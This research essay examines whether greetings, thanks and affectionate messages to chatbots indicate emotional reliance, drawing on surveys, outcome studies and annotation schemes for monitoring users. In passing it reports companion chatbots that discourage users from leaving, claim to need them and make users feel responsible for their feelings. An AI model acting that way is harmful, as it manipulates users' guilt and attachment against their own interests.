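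Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original experiment and reported in 2023 that people no longer treated desktop computers this way. She suggested that the effect may apply only to technology that is still new. Chatbots are newer and far more talkative than desktop computers, so her result doesn't show whether the effect holds for them. In the experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues, users stayed polite for longer when the AI had a human face as its icon, as would be expected if politeness were an automatic response to social cues. If familiarity weakens that response, frequent users should be ruder, but daily users were slightly more polite after statistical adjustment.

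An automatic response has no particular connection with reliance. It would depend on how human the program seems rather than on what the user needs from it, so the accountant and the man would both show it.

Habit is a related explanation, based on the person rather than the machine. One user quoted in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* says "please" and "thanks" because "it's how I would talk to a real person who was helping me". On this account, people who thank shop assistants also thank chatbots, whether or not they rely on them. Breaking the habit can feel odd, as it did for the TechRadar writer who stopped saying "please" and "thank you" and found the requests unnatural. Slight discomfort at leaving out a courtesy is therefore weak evidence of attachment, much weaker than lying awake late into the night.

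Other users are polite to protect their idea of themselves. "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot," one office worker told Talker Research. In Future's survey of 510 Americans and 518 Britons (sample sizes from Novyny.live's *Afraid of a machine uprising*), 82% of the polite Americans said that politeness is simply the right thing to do. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* gives 83% for the polite Britons. Someone with this motive would probably be courteous even if the chatbot's answers were cold, and may apologize for snapping at it without depending on it at all. A monitor that treated guilt toward a chatbot as a sign of dependence would flag some people who just have firm principles about manners.

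The remaining 17 to 18% of polite users in that survey said they were worried about a robot uprising. The two reasons add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't choose habit or any other reason, and some may have picked the uprising as a joke. Still, in Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 39% of respondents expected people's past behavior toward AI to be taken into account somehow one day. Šekrst and Karlić suspect that such caution explains why about one request in ten still had a politeness marker in 2025. The prompts don't show this, since habit would produce the same markers. A person who is polite out of fear doesn't trust the machine, which is, if anything, evidence against emotional reliance.

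People gave more varied reasons when they could answer freely. Zhu and Chu (2025) analyzed 287 answers to a question on the Chinese site Zhihu about whether to thank AI, in *To thank AI, or not to thank, that is the question*. About 64% of the writers were in favor and 21% against, and the rest were undecided or set conditions. Supporters' most common reason was the practical hope of getting better answers, a better model or a better future for humanity. Just-in-case caution was a close second, often expressed half-jokingly. The writers all chose to answer, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

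Users may say "please" before a request because they hope for better answers. That hope less easily explains a thank-you after the last answer, when the user has nothing left to gain in that conversation. Hoping for better answers implies that the user relies on the chatbot as a tool, which is different from relying on it for comfort.

Of the explanations for courtesy toward chatbots, only the belief that they have feelings directly predicts that courtesy and emotional reliance will rise together. Many early users of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules, believed it understood their emotions. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) recount in *Small Talk, Big Impact* that those users treated it with a politeness they usually kept for people. Some of the Zhihu writers likewise described AI as a friend, a pen pal or a lover, and felt they owed it thanks for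 emotional support. The belief makes reliance more likely but doesn't establish it, because a user can suspect that a chatbot has feelings and still thank it as they would a waiter, with no wish to talk to it again.

People's motives for these courtesies can also change. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes an experiment in which a chat program offered some users a ready-made reply thanking the chatbot, others a neutral acknowledgment, and others no suggestion. People who used the suggested thanks felt that the chatbot had made an effort and became more willing to use chatbots often. The result is a small piece of evidence for Malinowski's idea that exchanging courtesies creates ties, although willingness to use a product is very different from dependence.

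### The background a monitor has to work against

Purely social messages are rare in this kind of use, but a million prompts like those from 2025 would still include about 16,000 of them. If Šekrst and Karlić are right, nearly all of these would be habit, like the accountant's good-night.

The accountant's message closes a task, as such messages usually do in these logs. The man's message is unusual because it stands alone and he sends it every night, though politeness usually wears off. Neither fact proves dependence, since the night nurse's messages could look the same.

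The comparison data also has to come from the product being monitored. All the large samples here are from general chatbots that people use mostly for tasks. On a companion app, a conversation that consists only of "good night" may be ordinary, in which case a monitor tuned on Claude.ai or ChatGPT would flag it too often.

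## Emotional reliance and when it becomes unhealthy

Most courtesies to chatbots seem to come from habit, so identifying dependent users requires a better sign, and first a definition of dependence. Psychologists worked on that definition for decades before chatbots were common, and they disagreed about whether relying on other people for comfort is a weakness at all.

### Relying on other people

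*On the interpersonal regulation of emotions* (Ryan, La Guardia and colleagues, 2005) defines emotional reliance as a person's willingness to turn to others when something emotionally significant happens. Its questionnaire has ten sentences, such as "When I am alone or depressed, I would turn to (my) ____", which people rate for their mother, father, best friend and roommate, and for "no one". Some sentences concern happy occasions, so a woman who can't wait to tell a friend about her promotion is also relying on that friend in this sense.

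Among 195 undergraduates, those who were more willing to rely on others had better well-being, meaning fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety and more energy. The correlation was 0.29, so differences in reliance accounted for about 8% of the differences in well-being (0.29² ≈ 0.08). Students who said they would turn to "no one" tended to do worse. The researchers also surveyed 557 students in Russia, South Korea, Turkey and the United States, and concluded that reliance generally goes with greater well-being. But they didn't assign students to rely on anyone, so the happier students may simply have had kinder people around them.

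Older research had linked emotional reliance to mental illness, a finding Ryan and colleagues attribute to the questionnaires. The Interpersonal Dependency Inventory, a widely used test from 1977, has an "emotional reliance" section with statements such as "Disapproval by someone I care about is very painful to me." Someone can agree with that and never ask anybody for comfort. When the 195 students filled in both questionnaires, their scores on the two measures of "emotional reliance" had almost no correlation (−0.03). The researchers think the older one measures fear of being alone and a need for approval as well as reliance, and that the fear could explain the link with illness.

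Ryan and colleagues distinguish autonomy from independence, though many writers use the words interchangeably. In their usage, people are autonomous when they act willingly and independent when they don't rely on others. A woman who calls her brother after a bad day because she wants to is both dependent and autonomous. A man who phones his partner every hour because he panics otherwise is dependent but not autonomous. Someone who hides all his troubles because his father taught him to be ashamed of them is independent, but he isn't autonomous either.

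In a second study, with 160 undergraduates, the researchers asked why reliance goes with well-being. Students relied most on the people with whom they felt free, capable and close. When the researchers controlled for those feelings, the coefficient linking reliance to well-being fell from 0.33 to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that turning to someone helps to the extent that the person meets the need for those feelings. Chatbot users might also benefit if they felt understood and free in the conversation, but a study of students and their families can't establish that.

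Mothers were an exception. Students who relied heavily on a mother who met few of their needs had the lowest well-being. Ryan and colleagues suspect that some of these students felt compelled to turn to her no matter how she responded. The researchers had not predicted this result, found nothing like it for fathers, partners or friends, and asked others to repeat the study. If the result holds up, it is a fairly good example of a harmful kind of reliance, in which a person keeps going back to a source of support that doesn't help.

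The psychologist Robert Bornstein distinguishes destructive overdependence, dysfunctional detachment and healthy dependency, which means asking for help when the situation calls for it. People who take the Relationship Profile Test, a 30-item questionnaire, get a separate score for each. Bornstein and Thomson (2024), in *Intrapersonal dynamics of closeness versus distance*, gave the test to 229 adults and found that the way people saw themselves distinguished the three. Since detachment is also a problem in this scheme, a person can rely on others too little as well as too much.

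### What can look like reliance

Researchers and companies can count messages much more easily than they can measure reliance, so the count is a tempting substitute. *AI-RP*, a framework for studying relationships with AI (Rupprechter, Dienlin and Hartmann, 2026), separates communication with a chatbot, which it describes by frequency, breadth, depth and quality, from attachment and companionship, which it treats as possible results. People also mistake several other things for emotional reliance, though each can occur without it, as in these invented cases.

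| | What it means | Someone with little or none of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Turning to the chatbot for comfort or for help with feelings | A paramedic asks for a few calming words after the worst shifts, three or four times a year. He doesn't say what happened, finds the chatbot's style irritating and would use any other. |
| Frequent use | Using it often or for a long time | A programmer sends 200 messages a day, all about code, and would switch to a cheaper product tomorrow. |
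| Liking | Enjoying its company or manner | A retired teacher opens it once a month for its bad puns. When she is upset, she calls her sister. |
| Attachment | A bond with one particular chatbot, so that losing it would hurt | A man plans his week with a chatbot on Sundays and complains about it constantly, but he was sad for days when the company retired the old version. |
| Intimacy | Sharing private things | A woman describes her marriage in detail, once, so that the chatbot can draft a letter to her lawyer. |
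| Vulnerability | Circumstances or traits that make harm more likely | A recently widowed man who sees almost nobody uses a chatbot only to look up train times. |

These often occur together, and one can lead to another. Rupprechter and colleagues, for example, expect communication to build attachment, and the widower might one day ask the chatbot about something other than trains. But a classifier that measured one of these and labeled it reliance would be wrong about nearly everyone in the right-hand column.

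Relational harm is a separate concept, meaning a bad outcome that arises within or through the relationship with the AI. For example, a companion character that humiliates a new user in its second message may hurt him before he has come to rely on it.

### Where the line might be

The usual tests for unhealthy reliance on AI are exclusivity, compulsion and loss of autonomy. OpenAI's guide also includes negative effects on the rest of the user's life. None of these tests is based on how often someone uses the chatbot or how warmly they write to it.

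Relying only on a chatbot for emotional support is risky partly because an outage or a new version can remove it overnight. Cheung, Gardner and Anderson (2015) argue that people may do better if they spread their emotional needs over several relationships, each suited to a different need. They cite research in which people who turned to more supporters had a stronger sense that support was available, while how much they asked of each supporter was unrelated to that sense. That research concerned human supporters. Adding a chatbot to a sister and two friends may spread a person's needs more widely, but replacing the friends with it concentrates them.

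Exclusivity can also come from circumstances. A woman who cares for her husband around the clock may have only a chatbot to talk to after ten at night. Taking it away would leave her with no support, and a reminder to see friends would tell her something she already knows. Her situation is worrying, but the chatbot may not have caused any of it.

Compulsion is closer to what Ryan and colleagues mean by a lack of autonomy. The man who can't sleep without his good-night exchange feels driven to it. Another man might also say good night to a chatbot every evening, except when he has visitors and forgets, which doesn't bother him. Counting messages would barely distinguish the two men. People may not discover a compulsion until they try to stop, so users who have never tried may not be able to report one.

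People can also lose autonomy without feeling any craving. A woman who used to answer her sister's texts without thinking might now ask a chatbot about each reply and no longer trust herself to write one alone. She may be happy with this arrangement. An outsider could reasonably think she has lost something, but she might answer that she has always found her sister difficult and welcomes the help. Settling the question would require finding out whether she would still choose the arrangement after thinking it over.

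Harms such as missed work, lost sleep or neglected friends are more concrete. Identifying them requires comparing the person's life with how it was before, and showing that the chatbot caused the change. For example, a man who uses a chatbot may have stopped calling his friend because they quarreled, in which case the chatbot filled a gap that already existed. Only somebody who knows why the calls stopped can say whether losing the friend was a result of using the chatbot or a reason for it.

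### The dispute over "AI addiction"

Some researchers go further and treat heavy chatbot use as a possible addiction. Many studies of behavioral addictions, such as gambling or gaming, use six criteria from the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Each is easy to apply to the man with the good-night message. For instance, he may lie awake without the exchange, which resembles withdrawal. But each criterion can also be met in a harmless way.

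| Criterion | What it means | A harmless case that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | A novelist who edits with a chatbot thinks about the book all day. |
| Mood change | The person uses it to feel different | An office worker relaxes with chatbot word games on the train home. |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | A beginner in Spanish moves from ten minutes of practice a day to an hour. |
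| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | A programmer is irritable during an outage the day before a deadline. |
| Conflict | It causes trouble with other people or duties | A couple argue about a phone at dinner. |
| Relapse | The person goes back to it after trying to stop | A student gives up chatbots for a month and returns when exams begin. |

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object to the label for this reason. By early 2025, researchers had developed at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all based on criteria for drug and alcohol disorders. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues point out that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics and that researchers have treated everyday behavior as illness before. They argue that calling a behavior addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences,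 impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, meaning the person can no longer manage ordinary life. They found no such robust evidence for chatbots, and they think a careless label could lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

But an illness can be real even if it affects few of the people exposed to its cause. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to drugs, which many people use without becoming addicted but which destroy the lives of others. A survey of average users could miss the people who are badly affected. More recent research has begun to supply the missing evidence. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study, presented at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, in which some people had developed addictive patterns of use that affected their daily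 lives. The researchers think chatbots' design may be partly to blame, because chatbots grant almost any request instantly and with little effort.

Such a study can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. It also doesn't answer the objection to the scales, since a questionnaire borrowed from alcohol research will give the novelist and the Spanish learner several points each. The two sides disagree less about individual cases than about the word "addiction". Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues require impaired control and real damage, and OpenAI's guide similarly uses harm as a criterion. Someone who can't stop, suffers for it and has lost a job over it has a problem by either standard. A monitor is meant to find people who may need help, so it can leave the diagnosis of addiction to clinicians.

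Newer questionnaires try to avoid the addiction model. The LLM-D12, a 12-item scale from 2025, separately scores instrumental dependency (relying on a language model for decisions and mental work) and relationship dependency (seeing the model as a companion or a being with feelings). This helps distinguish a student who can't write an essay without a chatbot from someone who loses sleep over one. However, the relationship score mostly measures how people see the model, so a cheerful user who thinks of a chatbot as a sort of friend could score fairly high without losing sleep or neglecting anyone.

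Ryan and colleagues' complaint about the 1977 inventory therefore also applies to questionnaires about AI. If a dependence scale includes questions about fondness, fond users will score as dependent by definition, and a study that uses the scale will appear to show that warmth predicts dependence.

### What the outcome studies found

Three large studies connect people's use of chatbots with how they are doing. They measured different outcomes, and only one involved random assignment.

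*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or a free choice of topic). Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They answered questions about loneliness, social contact, dependence and problematic use at the start and end of the trial.

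The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in, but they chose how much to use it rather than being randomly assigned an amount. The analysis adjusted for each person's scores at the start, so heavy users beginning the month lonelier doesn't fully explain the result. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more.

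Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, similarly warned in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people. She noted that the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. Without one, the trial also can't show that chatbots helped, even though participants were on average less lonely at the end. Some would probably have felt better after four weeks anyway, especially those who joined at a bad time.

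Participants who trusted the chatbot more (coefficient 0.13), or saw it more as a friend (0.04), were also more dependent on it at the end. Both measures came from the final questionnaire, so dependence may have increased the trust. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended it more dependent (0.12). The researchers did not report greetings, thanks or farewells as predictors of any outcome.

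The trial does provide some indirect evidence about friendly talk. People with the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions than people in the text or neutral-voice groups. If small talk quickly made people dependent, that group should have ended the month more dependent, but the researchers detected no such difference. This is weak evidence, because the engaging voice differed in other ways that could have offset an effect of small talk. People also used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and Malinowski's ties might take longer to form.

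In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, often for company. Of these users, 237 also donated chats totaling 464,687 messages. The survey measured well-being with six questions on topics including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging.

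People who gave companionship as their main reason for using the site had lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used it intensively and those who disclosed more about themselves. Among users in general, however, more intense use was associated with higher well-being. Monitoring intensity alone would therefore have been misleading for much of this sample.

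The study looked at people at only one point in time, so it can't show whether companionship with a chatbot lowers well-being or whether unhappy people seek it out. People with fewer close contacts offline were somewhat more likely to name companionship as their main use. This fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, and both could be true of the same person.

Zhang and colleagues also found that only 11.8% of people named companionship as their main use, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were storytelling. Most of the donors who used the site mainly for entertainment had romantic conversations with characters, where an "I love you" may be part of the plot.

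Affectionate words don't seem to be a good sign of trouble, since this site's survey suggests far fewer troubled users than those words would predict. However, the researchers tested only purpose, intensity and disclosure, not whether friendly phrases helped predict well-being once those three were known.

*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer records. It covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada, who also completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. It compares the histories of the 195 people who scored 10 or more, which means at least moderate symptoms, with those of the other 571.

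| | Below 10 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations about loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations seeking support* | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| "I", "me" and similar words, per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |

*In a subset with extra conversations about health.

These differences are statistically reliable but modest. People with more symptoms still used ChatGPT mostly for other things, and about 86% of their conversations were outside the late-night hours. The group with fewer symptoms was almost three times as large, so it would account for about two-thirds of the late-night conversations if everyone used ChatGPT equally often. Sehgal and colleagues list shift work, insomnia, caregiving and loneliness as possible reasons for night use, but they can't tell from their data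 whether someone is awake because of work or insomnia.

Sehgal and colleagues also tried to predict from language alone who had scored 10 or more. Their best model used the kinds of words in users' messages and had an AUROC of 0.591. This means that, given one random person from each group, it would rank the person with more symptoms higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its normal setting, the model identified 49% of the people with more symptoms, but only 34% of the people it flagged were in that group. It flagged about 95 people in this sample correctly and about 180 wrongly. The researchers conclude that the method is too weak for screening.

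Depression is also different from dependence, since a depressed person may use ChatGPT only for recipes and a dependent one may have no symptoms of depression. The study can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse, or whether people used it instead of human support or alongside it. The researchers measured topics, timing, disclosure and word categories. They did not test greetings and thanks, so the study provides no evidence that a friendly message predicts depression, let alone dependence.

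Someone who reads one conversation at a time may miss a pattern, because each conversation may look ordinary on its own. In conversations about health, ChatGPT recommended a professional about equally often to both groups (16.0% and 16.9%), though people with more symptoms disclosed more and sought support more often. Among people who had used ChatGPT for at least six months, those with more symptoms also had more months in which mental health, loneliness or trouble with other people took up an unusual share of their conversations.

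## Words that could be either, and tests for telling them apart

A reader with someone's whole chat history still has to decide what each message means. Six kinds of friendly message are especially hard to interpret because people say them to each other every day and dependent users write them too.

### Six ambiguous messages

A user who types "Thank you, I feel better" after describing a bad day at work may only be ending the conversation politely, or may be truthfully reporting that the chatbot calmed them down, which would be emotional reliance. Researchers' labeling instructions differ on such messages. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI assistants can weaken people's independence, does not count it as attachment when a user says that talking through anxiety has helped and that they appreciate it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and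 colleagues, 2026), a study of chats with companion apps, counts "acknowledging emotional relief" as a form of emotional dependence.

One participant in the companion study thanked a chatbot called Lexa and said their talk had made her feel much better. Her other messages help to interpret this one. She brought Lexa one family or relationship problem after another and said she couldn't afford a therapist. But she also had good friends and followed Lexa's advice to confide in other people. She clearly relied on Lexa, though her thanks don't show that she relied on it too much. It would help to know whom she turns to the next time she feels bad, and whether she feels she has a choice.

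People end family phone calls with "love you" so often that they sometimes say it by accident to a boss or a plumber. The woman who thanked Lexa also wrote "I will always love you", and said she was grateful for its help through some of the hardest times in her life. The word "always" and the reason she gives make this a declaration of love rather than a routine sign-off. Such a declaration is evidence of attachment, which Sharma and colleagues rate separately from reliance. They put declarations of love at the top of a four-level attachment scale, so an annotator who mistook the accountant's "love you" for one would move her from the bottom of the scale, or near it, to the top.

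A pet name is even weaker evidence. In parts of England a bus driver may call every passenger "love", and a user from there may type "thanks, love" to a chatbot without noticing. For another user, "darling" may be the name of one character they have spent months shaping. Sharma and colleagues give annotators an example in which a user writes "Good morning, darling", has spent three hours making sure the character will carry over to a new chat, and cried when an earlier session reset, all of which would be just as worrying if the user hadn't written "darling".

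An annotator could check whether the user calls other people by the same pet name, and whether the chatbot used a pet name first, as a companion app may do. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the full paper on OpenAI's platform study, includes a pet-name classifier that covers only the chatbot's messages, so it would flag the app's "sweetie" but not the user's "darling".

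Most people who type "How are you today?" to a chatbot probably want only a brief, polite reply, but a few really want to know. In interviews for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which developed a questionnaire about emotional bonds with AI, four of 52 participants described comforting the AI or responding to its moods. The user's next message usually shows which they meant. A user who reads "Doing great!" and pastes in a spreadsheet was just saying hello, while one who replies that the chatbot sounds flat today and asks whether they have upset it wanted to know how it was.

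Asking users whether they think the chatbot is a person would not distinguish social ritual from emotional reliance. For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika and interviewed 30. Some were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities.

The meaning of "I missed you" depends on the time apart before it. Friends say it after a holiday, when it often means little more than "nice to see you again". A user who says it after two weeks in the mountains without the app has shown that he can manage without it. Another user may say it after a morning of meetings in which she could think of nothing but the app. Sharma and colleagues similarly treat "I look forward to talking" as a sign of mild attachment and "I wish I could talk right now" as a sign of moderate attachment.

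It also matters who said it first. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions that discourage users from leaving, reported that their companions often spoke of needing them. If a chatbot opens with "I missed you", a user may reply "I missed you too" out of politeness, without having missed the chatbot.

A nightly good-night message is perhaps the hardest of the six to classify, because people repeat both pleasant routines and compulsions. In their instructions, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user whose "nice little ritual" is a cup of tea and a chat with the AI, which they rate as mild attachment. An observer would learn more from one missed night than from forty ordinary ones, since a user with a pleasant routine would sleep anyway.

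Which product someone is using gives a rough clue to how to read all these messages. In *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, Rocha (2025) studied a Reddit forum for Replika users and observed that these users welcome attachment, whereas people expect some detachment from a search engine. But many people use products for things other than their intended purpose. Manoli and colleagues found users who used Replika for help with writing and confided in ChatGPT.

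### Six criteria

Six criteria cover the facts that would decide these cases. They combine findings from research on ritual and on reliance, but they are not a validated test, and each has exceptions.

A message's position can show that it serves to open or close a conversation. Most of the greetings and thanks that Šekrst and Karlić found were part of an exchange about a task, which is where a ritual would normally occur. The replying model and a monitor can both check position, since they need only the current conversation. But a lonely user can invent a task. If a woman asks for a recipe every night, never cooks it, and wants only the good-night that follows, her farewell still comes where a ritual one would.

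Another test is whether the user would be just as happy with a different phrase. If "cheers, bye" would do as well as "good night, love you", the words are probably only a formula. A monitor can check whether someone varies their farewells from day to day, and the replying model can check whether they accept a plain "Sleep well". Some Replika users would not accept it. Rocha found that they hear slang, typos and affection as real and scripted lines as the voice of the company, and that they teach each other to avoid triggering the scripts.

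Fixed wording alone is a poor sign of need. A father who has said "See you later, alligator" to his children for ten years might type it to a chatbot every evening, yet not mind skipping it. A better test is whether anything could replace the chatbot's answer.

The user's reaction when the chatbot does not return the ritual is often more revealing. Sharma and colleagues tell annotators to focus on "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" and to rate dependency as "none" if the user can function normally, however much they use the AI. In the interviews about emotional bonds, 33 of the 52 participants described negative reactions to the AI being unavailable or losing its memory. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues complained to her companion that it no longer sent her messages, gifts, flowers and poems.

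The replying model can read a user's complaints about an outage, and a monitor may detect repeated attempts to reconnect, but only the user knows whether they lost sleep. Researchers can ask users about such reactions. OpenAI, for example, asked users in a survey whether losing ChatGPT for a while would upset them. A developer could also test for emotional reliance by deliberately withholding replies, but this would hurt the users who are reliant.

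A strong reaction can have an ordinary cause. A man in the companion study told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked for his name. He was angry and heartbroken, as he might have been if a human helpline had responded the same way. OpenAI's classifier for distress at unavailability could also flag ordinary frustration, because its indicators include frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose. That could describe a programmer whose code still won't run.

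An observer can also compare the ritual with how the user treats other people. The accountant says "love you" to her family, so her message to the chatbot fits her usual manners. That explanation doesn't fit a man who has dropped his friends and says good night only to a chatbot. Making this comparison usually takes an interview or a survey. The model can ask the user, but a monitor has only what the user happens to mention, such as "It's easier to talk to you than to my friends", which OpenAI's classifiers treat as a preference for the chatbot.

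This criterion fails for someone who depends on other people as heavily as on a chatbot. A woman who asks both her sister and a chatbot for reassurance six times a day treats them alike, but she may be unable to stop either habit. The comparison can also be unfair to the user. Participants in the study by Manoli and colleagues valued chatbots for their constant availability and endless tolerance, which no friend can match. Someone who says good night only to a chatbot at three in the morning may do so because no friends are awake.

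Users who say the words to calm themselves are relying on the AI emotionally, whether or not that reliance is healthy. Sharma and colleagues describe a user with chronic anxiety who has talked to an AI three or four times a week for six months because it helps them calm down. The user also has a therapist and a supportive partner. When the AI is unavailable, they text the partner or do breathing exercises, which is harder and takes longer, but they manage. Sharma and colleagues rate this as moderate dependency, the second-highest of four levels. Another reader could reasonably see someone who makes good use of several kinds of support.

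The model and the monitor can apply this criterion only when users explain why they are writing. Otherwise, a researcher has to ask them. A calming ritual may also be easy to give up. For example, a man with insomnia might end every day with tea, two pages of a novel and a good-night to the chatbot. All three relax him, but he could drop any one of them.

Recurrence with loss of control comes closest to what psychologists mean by compulsion. In another example from the same instructions, a user returns three times in one day about a conflict with a boss, after trying journaling and talking to a partner, and doesn't know why they can't handle it alone. A monitor can count the returns, but it can detect the loss of control only if the user mentions it. Users seem to mention it rarely. In 114 transcripts, annotators for Nguyen and colleagues found only one message reporting compulsive return,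 and none of the classifiers detected it.

People may also keep up an unwanted ritual out of duty. Companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* made users feel responsible for the companions' emotional well-being. A woman might say good night to such a companion every evening and wish she could stop, but continue because she thinks stopping would be unkind. She would sleep well without the ritual. Her problem is guilt, and the developer could relieve much of it by changing what the companion says.

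The criteria are easier to judge if we apply them to the same three people. Suppose the night nurse enjoys saying good night to the chatbot after a shift but sometimes forgets.

| | Accountant | Night nurse | Man who can't sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Ends two hours of tax work | Stands alone | Stands alone |
| Another formula | Would do | Would do | Would do only if he got an answer |
| No reply | She doesn't notice | She goes to bed | He lies awake |
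| Human relationships | Says the same to her family | Says good night to her colleagues too | Has stopped calling his friend |
| Self-calming | No | A little | Yes |
| Recurrence and control | Occasional | Every shift, but she can skip it | Every night, and he can't skip it |

A monitor that has only the messages and their times can fill in the first row and the frequency in the last, but neither separates the nurse from the man. To tell them apart, it would need an outage or a remark from one of them about what the message means. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on recurring and compounding patterns instead of isolated signals. Recurrence alone would flag the nurse, so the recommendation would help her only if the monitor also waited for other signs.

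### Role-play, irony and unfamiliar manners

People say things in role-play that they don't mean. On a companion app, a user playing a sailor's wife in 1850 may write "I can't live without you." Nguyen and colleagues therefore went through 155 transcripts by hand and removed 41 that consisted only of storytelling. The instructions for OpenAI's classifiers also exclude any story that the user wants help writing.

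The line between storytelling and emotional reliance is not always clear. One conversation that Nguyen and colleagues kept is about a fictional breakup with a chatbot called Jennifer, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the jealousy in it is the user's own. Fiction can also contain real reliance. For example, a man might act out the same bedtime scene with the same invented wife every night and be unable to sleep without it. A researcher who excluded all storytelling would miss cases like his.

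Irony also makes messages hard to classify. A programmer whose code finally runs may type "marry me" or "I literally can't function without you". Sharma and colleagues list the second phrase as language that suggests severe dependency. They also tell annotators to rely on what users explicitly say and not to read too much into politeness or enthusiasm. This helps annotators avoid mistaking politeness for dependency, but it makes them more likely to take jokes literally. Annotators can also mistake a real admission for a joke, because someone may write "lol I'm basically addicted to you" when joking is the only way they can bring themselves to admit it.

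People writing in a second language can use stronger words than they intend. A Spanish speaker who translates the affectionate *te quiero mucho* word for word gets "I want you a lot", and a Brazilian who signs off with "kisses" is translating the everyday *beijos*. Neurodivergent users may also behave in ways a monitor doesn't expect. Some autistic people find a change to any routine upsetting. If one of them protests when the chatbot words its good-night differently, the protest may be about the change and have little to do with the chatbot's company. Another may skip greetings and still depend heavily on the chatbot. These are reasons for caution, but they don't establish how often monitors make such errors.

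A culture's rituals can also sound too intimate to outsiders. Persian speakers may end a phone call with *ghorbanat*, which means roughly "may I be sacrificed for you" but is about as serious as "take care". A monitor reading a literal English translation could easily mistake it for a sign of crisis.

The practical reasons for courtesy also differ between languages. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models responded to different levels of politeness. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. A Hindi speaker who addresses a chatbot with great deference may just have learned that deference gets better answers.

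### How well models recognize ritual

Persian also provides some of the best evidence on whether models can recognize ritual. Iranians practice a ritual politeness called taarof, in which people often don't literally mean what they say. For example, a taxi driver may tell a passenger at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time," but the passenger should insist on paying.

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 450 role-play scenarios of this kind. Persian manners call for taarof in 70% of them, and in the rest it would be out of place. Each model read a description of the setting, its own role and the other person's words, and then replied. GPT-4 judged whether the reply matched the expected behavior, and it agreed with human judgments in 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people, 11 in each of three groups.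 One group was heritage speakers, who have a family connection to the language but usually grew up elsewhere.

| | Correct when taarof is expected | Correct when it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with taarof. Their common mistakes included accepting an offer at once, as if the other person meant it. Some of the non-Iranians also mistook ritual for aggression. In one scenario, a host presses chocolate on a guest with the words "I won't take no for an answer", and a participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

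The models did much better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, and DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. The models could evidently handle taarof better than their English responses showed. A chatbot may therefore be more likely to misunderstand an Iranian who writes in English but keeps her Persian manners.

A general politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Similarly, in *T-FIX* (2025), experts who checked models' explanations trusted the model more on overt cues such as "thank you" and "please" than on politeness that depended on context or culture. A monitor could therefore detect thanks very well and still misjudge what they mean.

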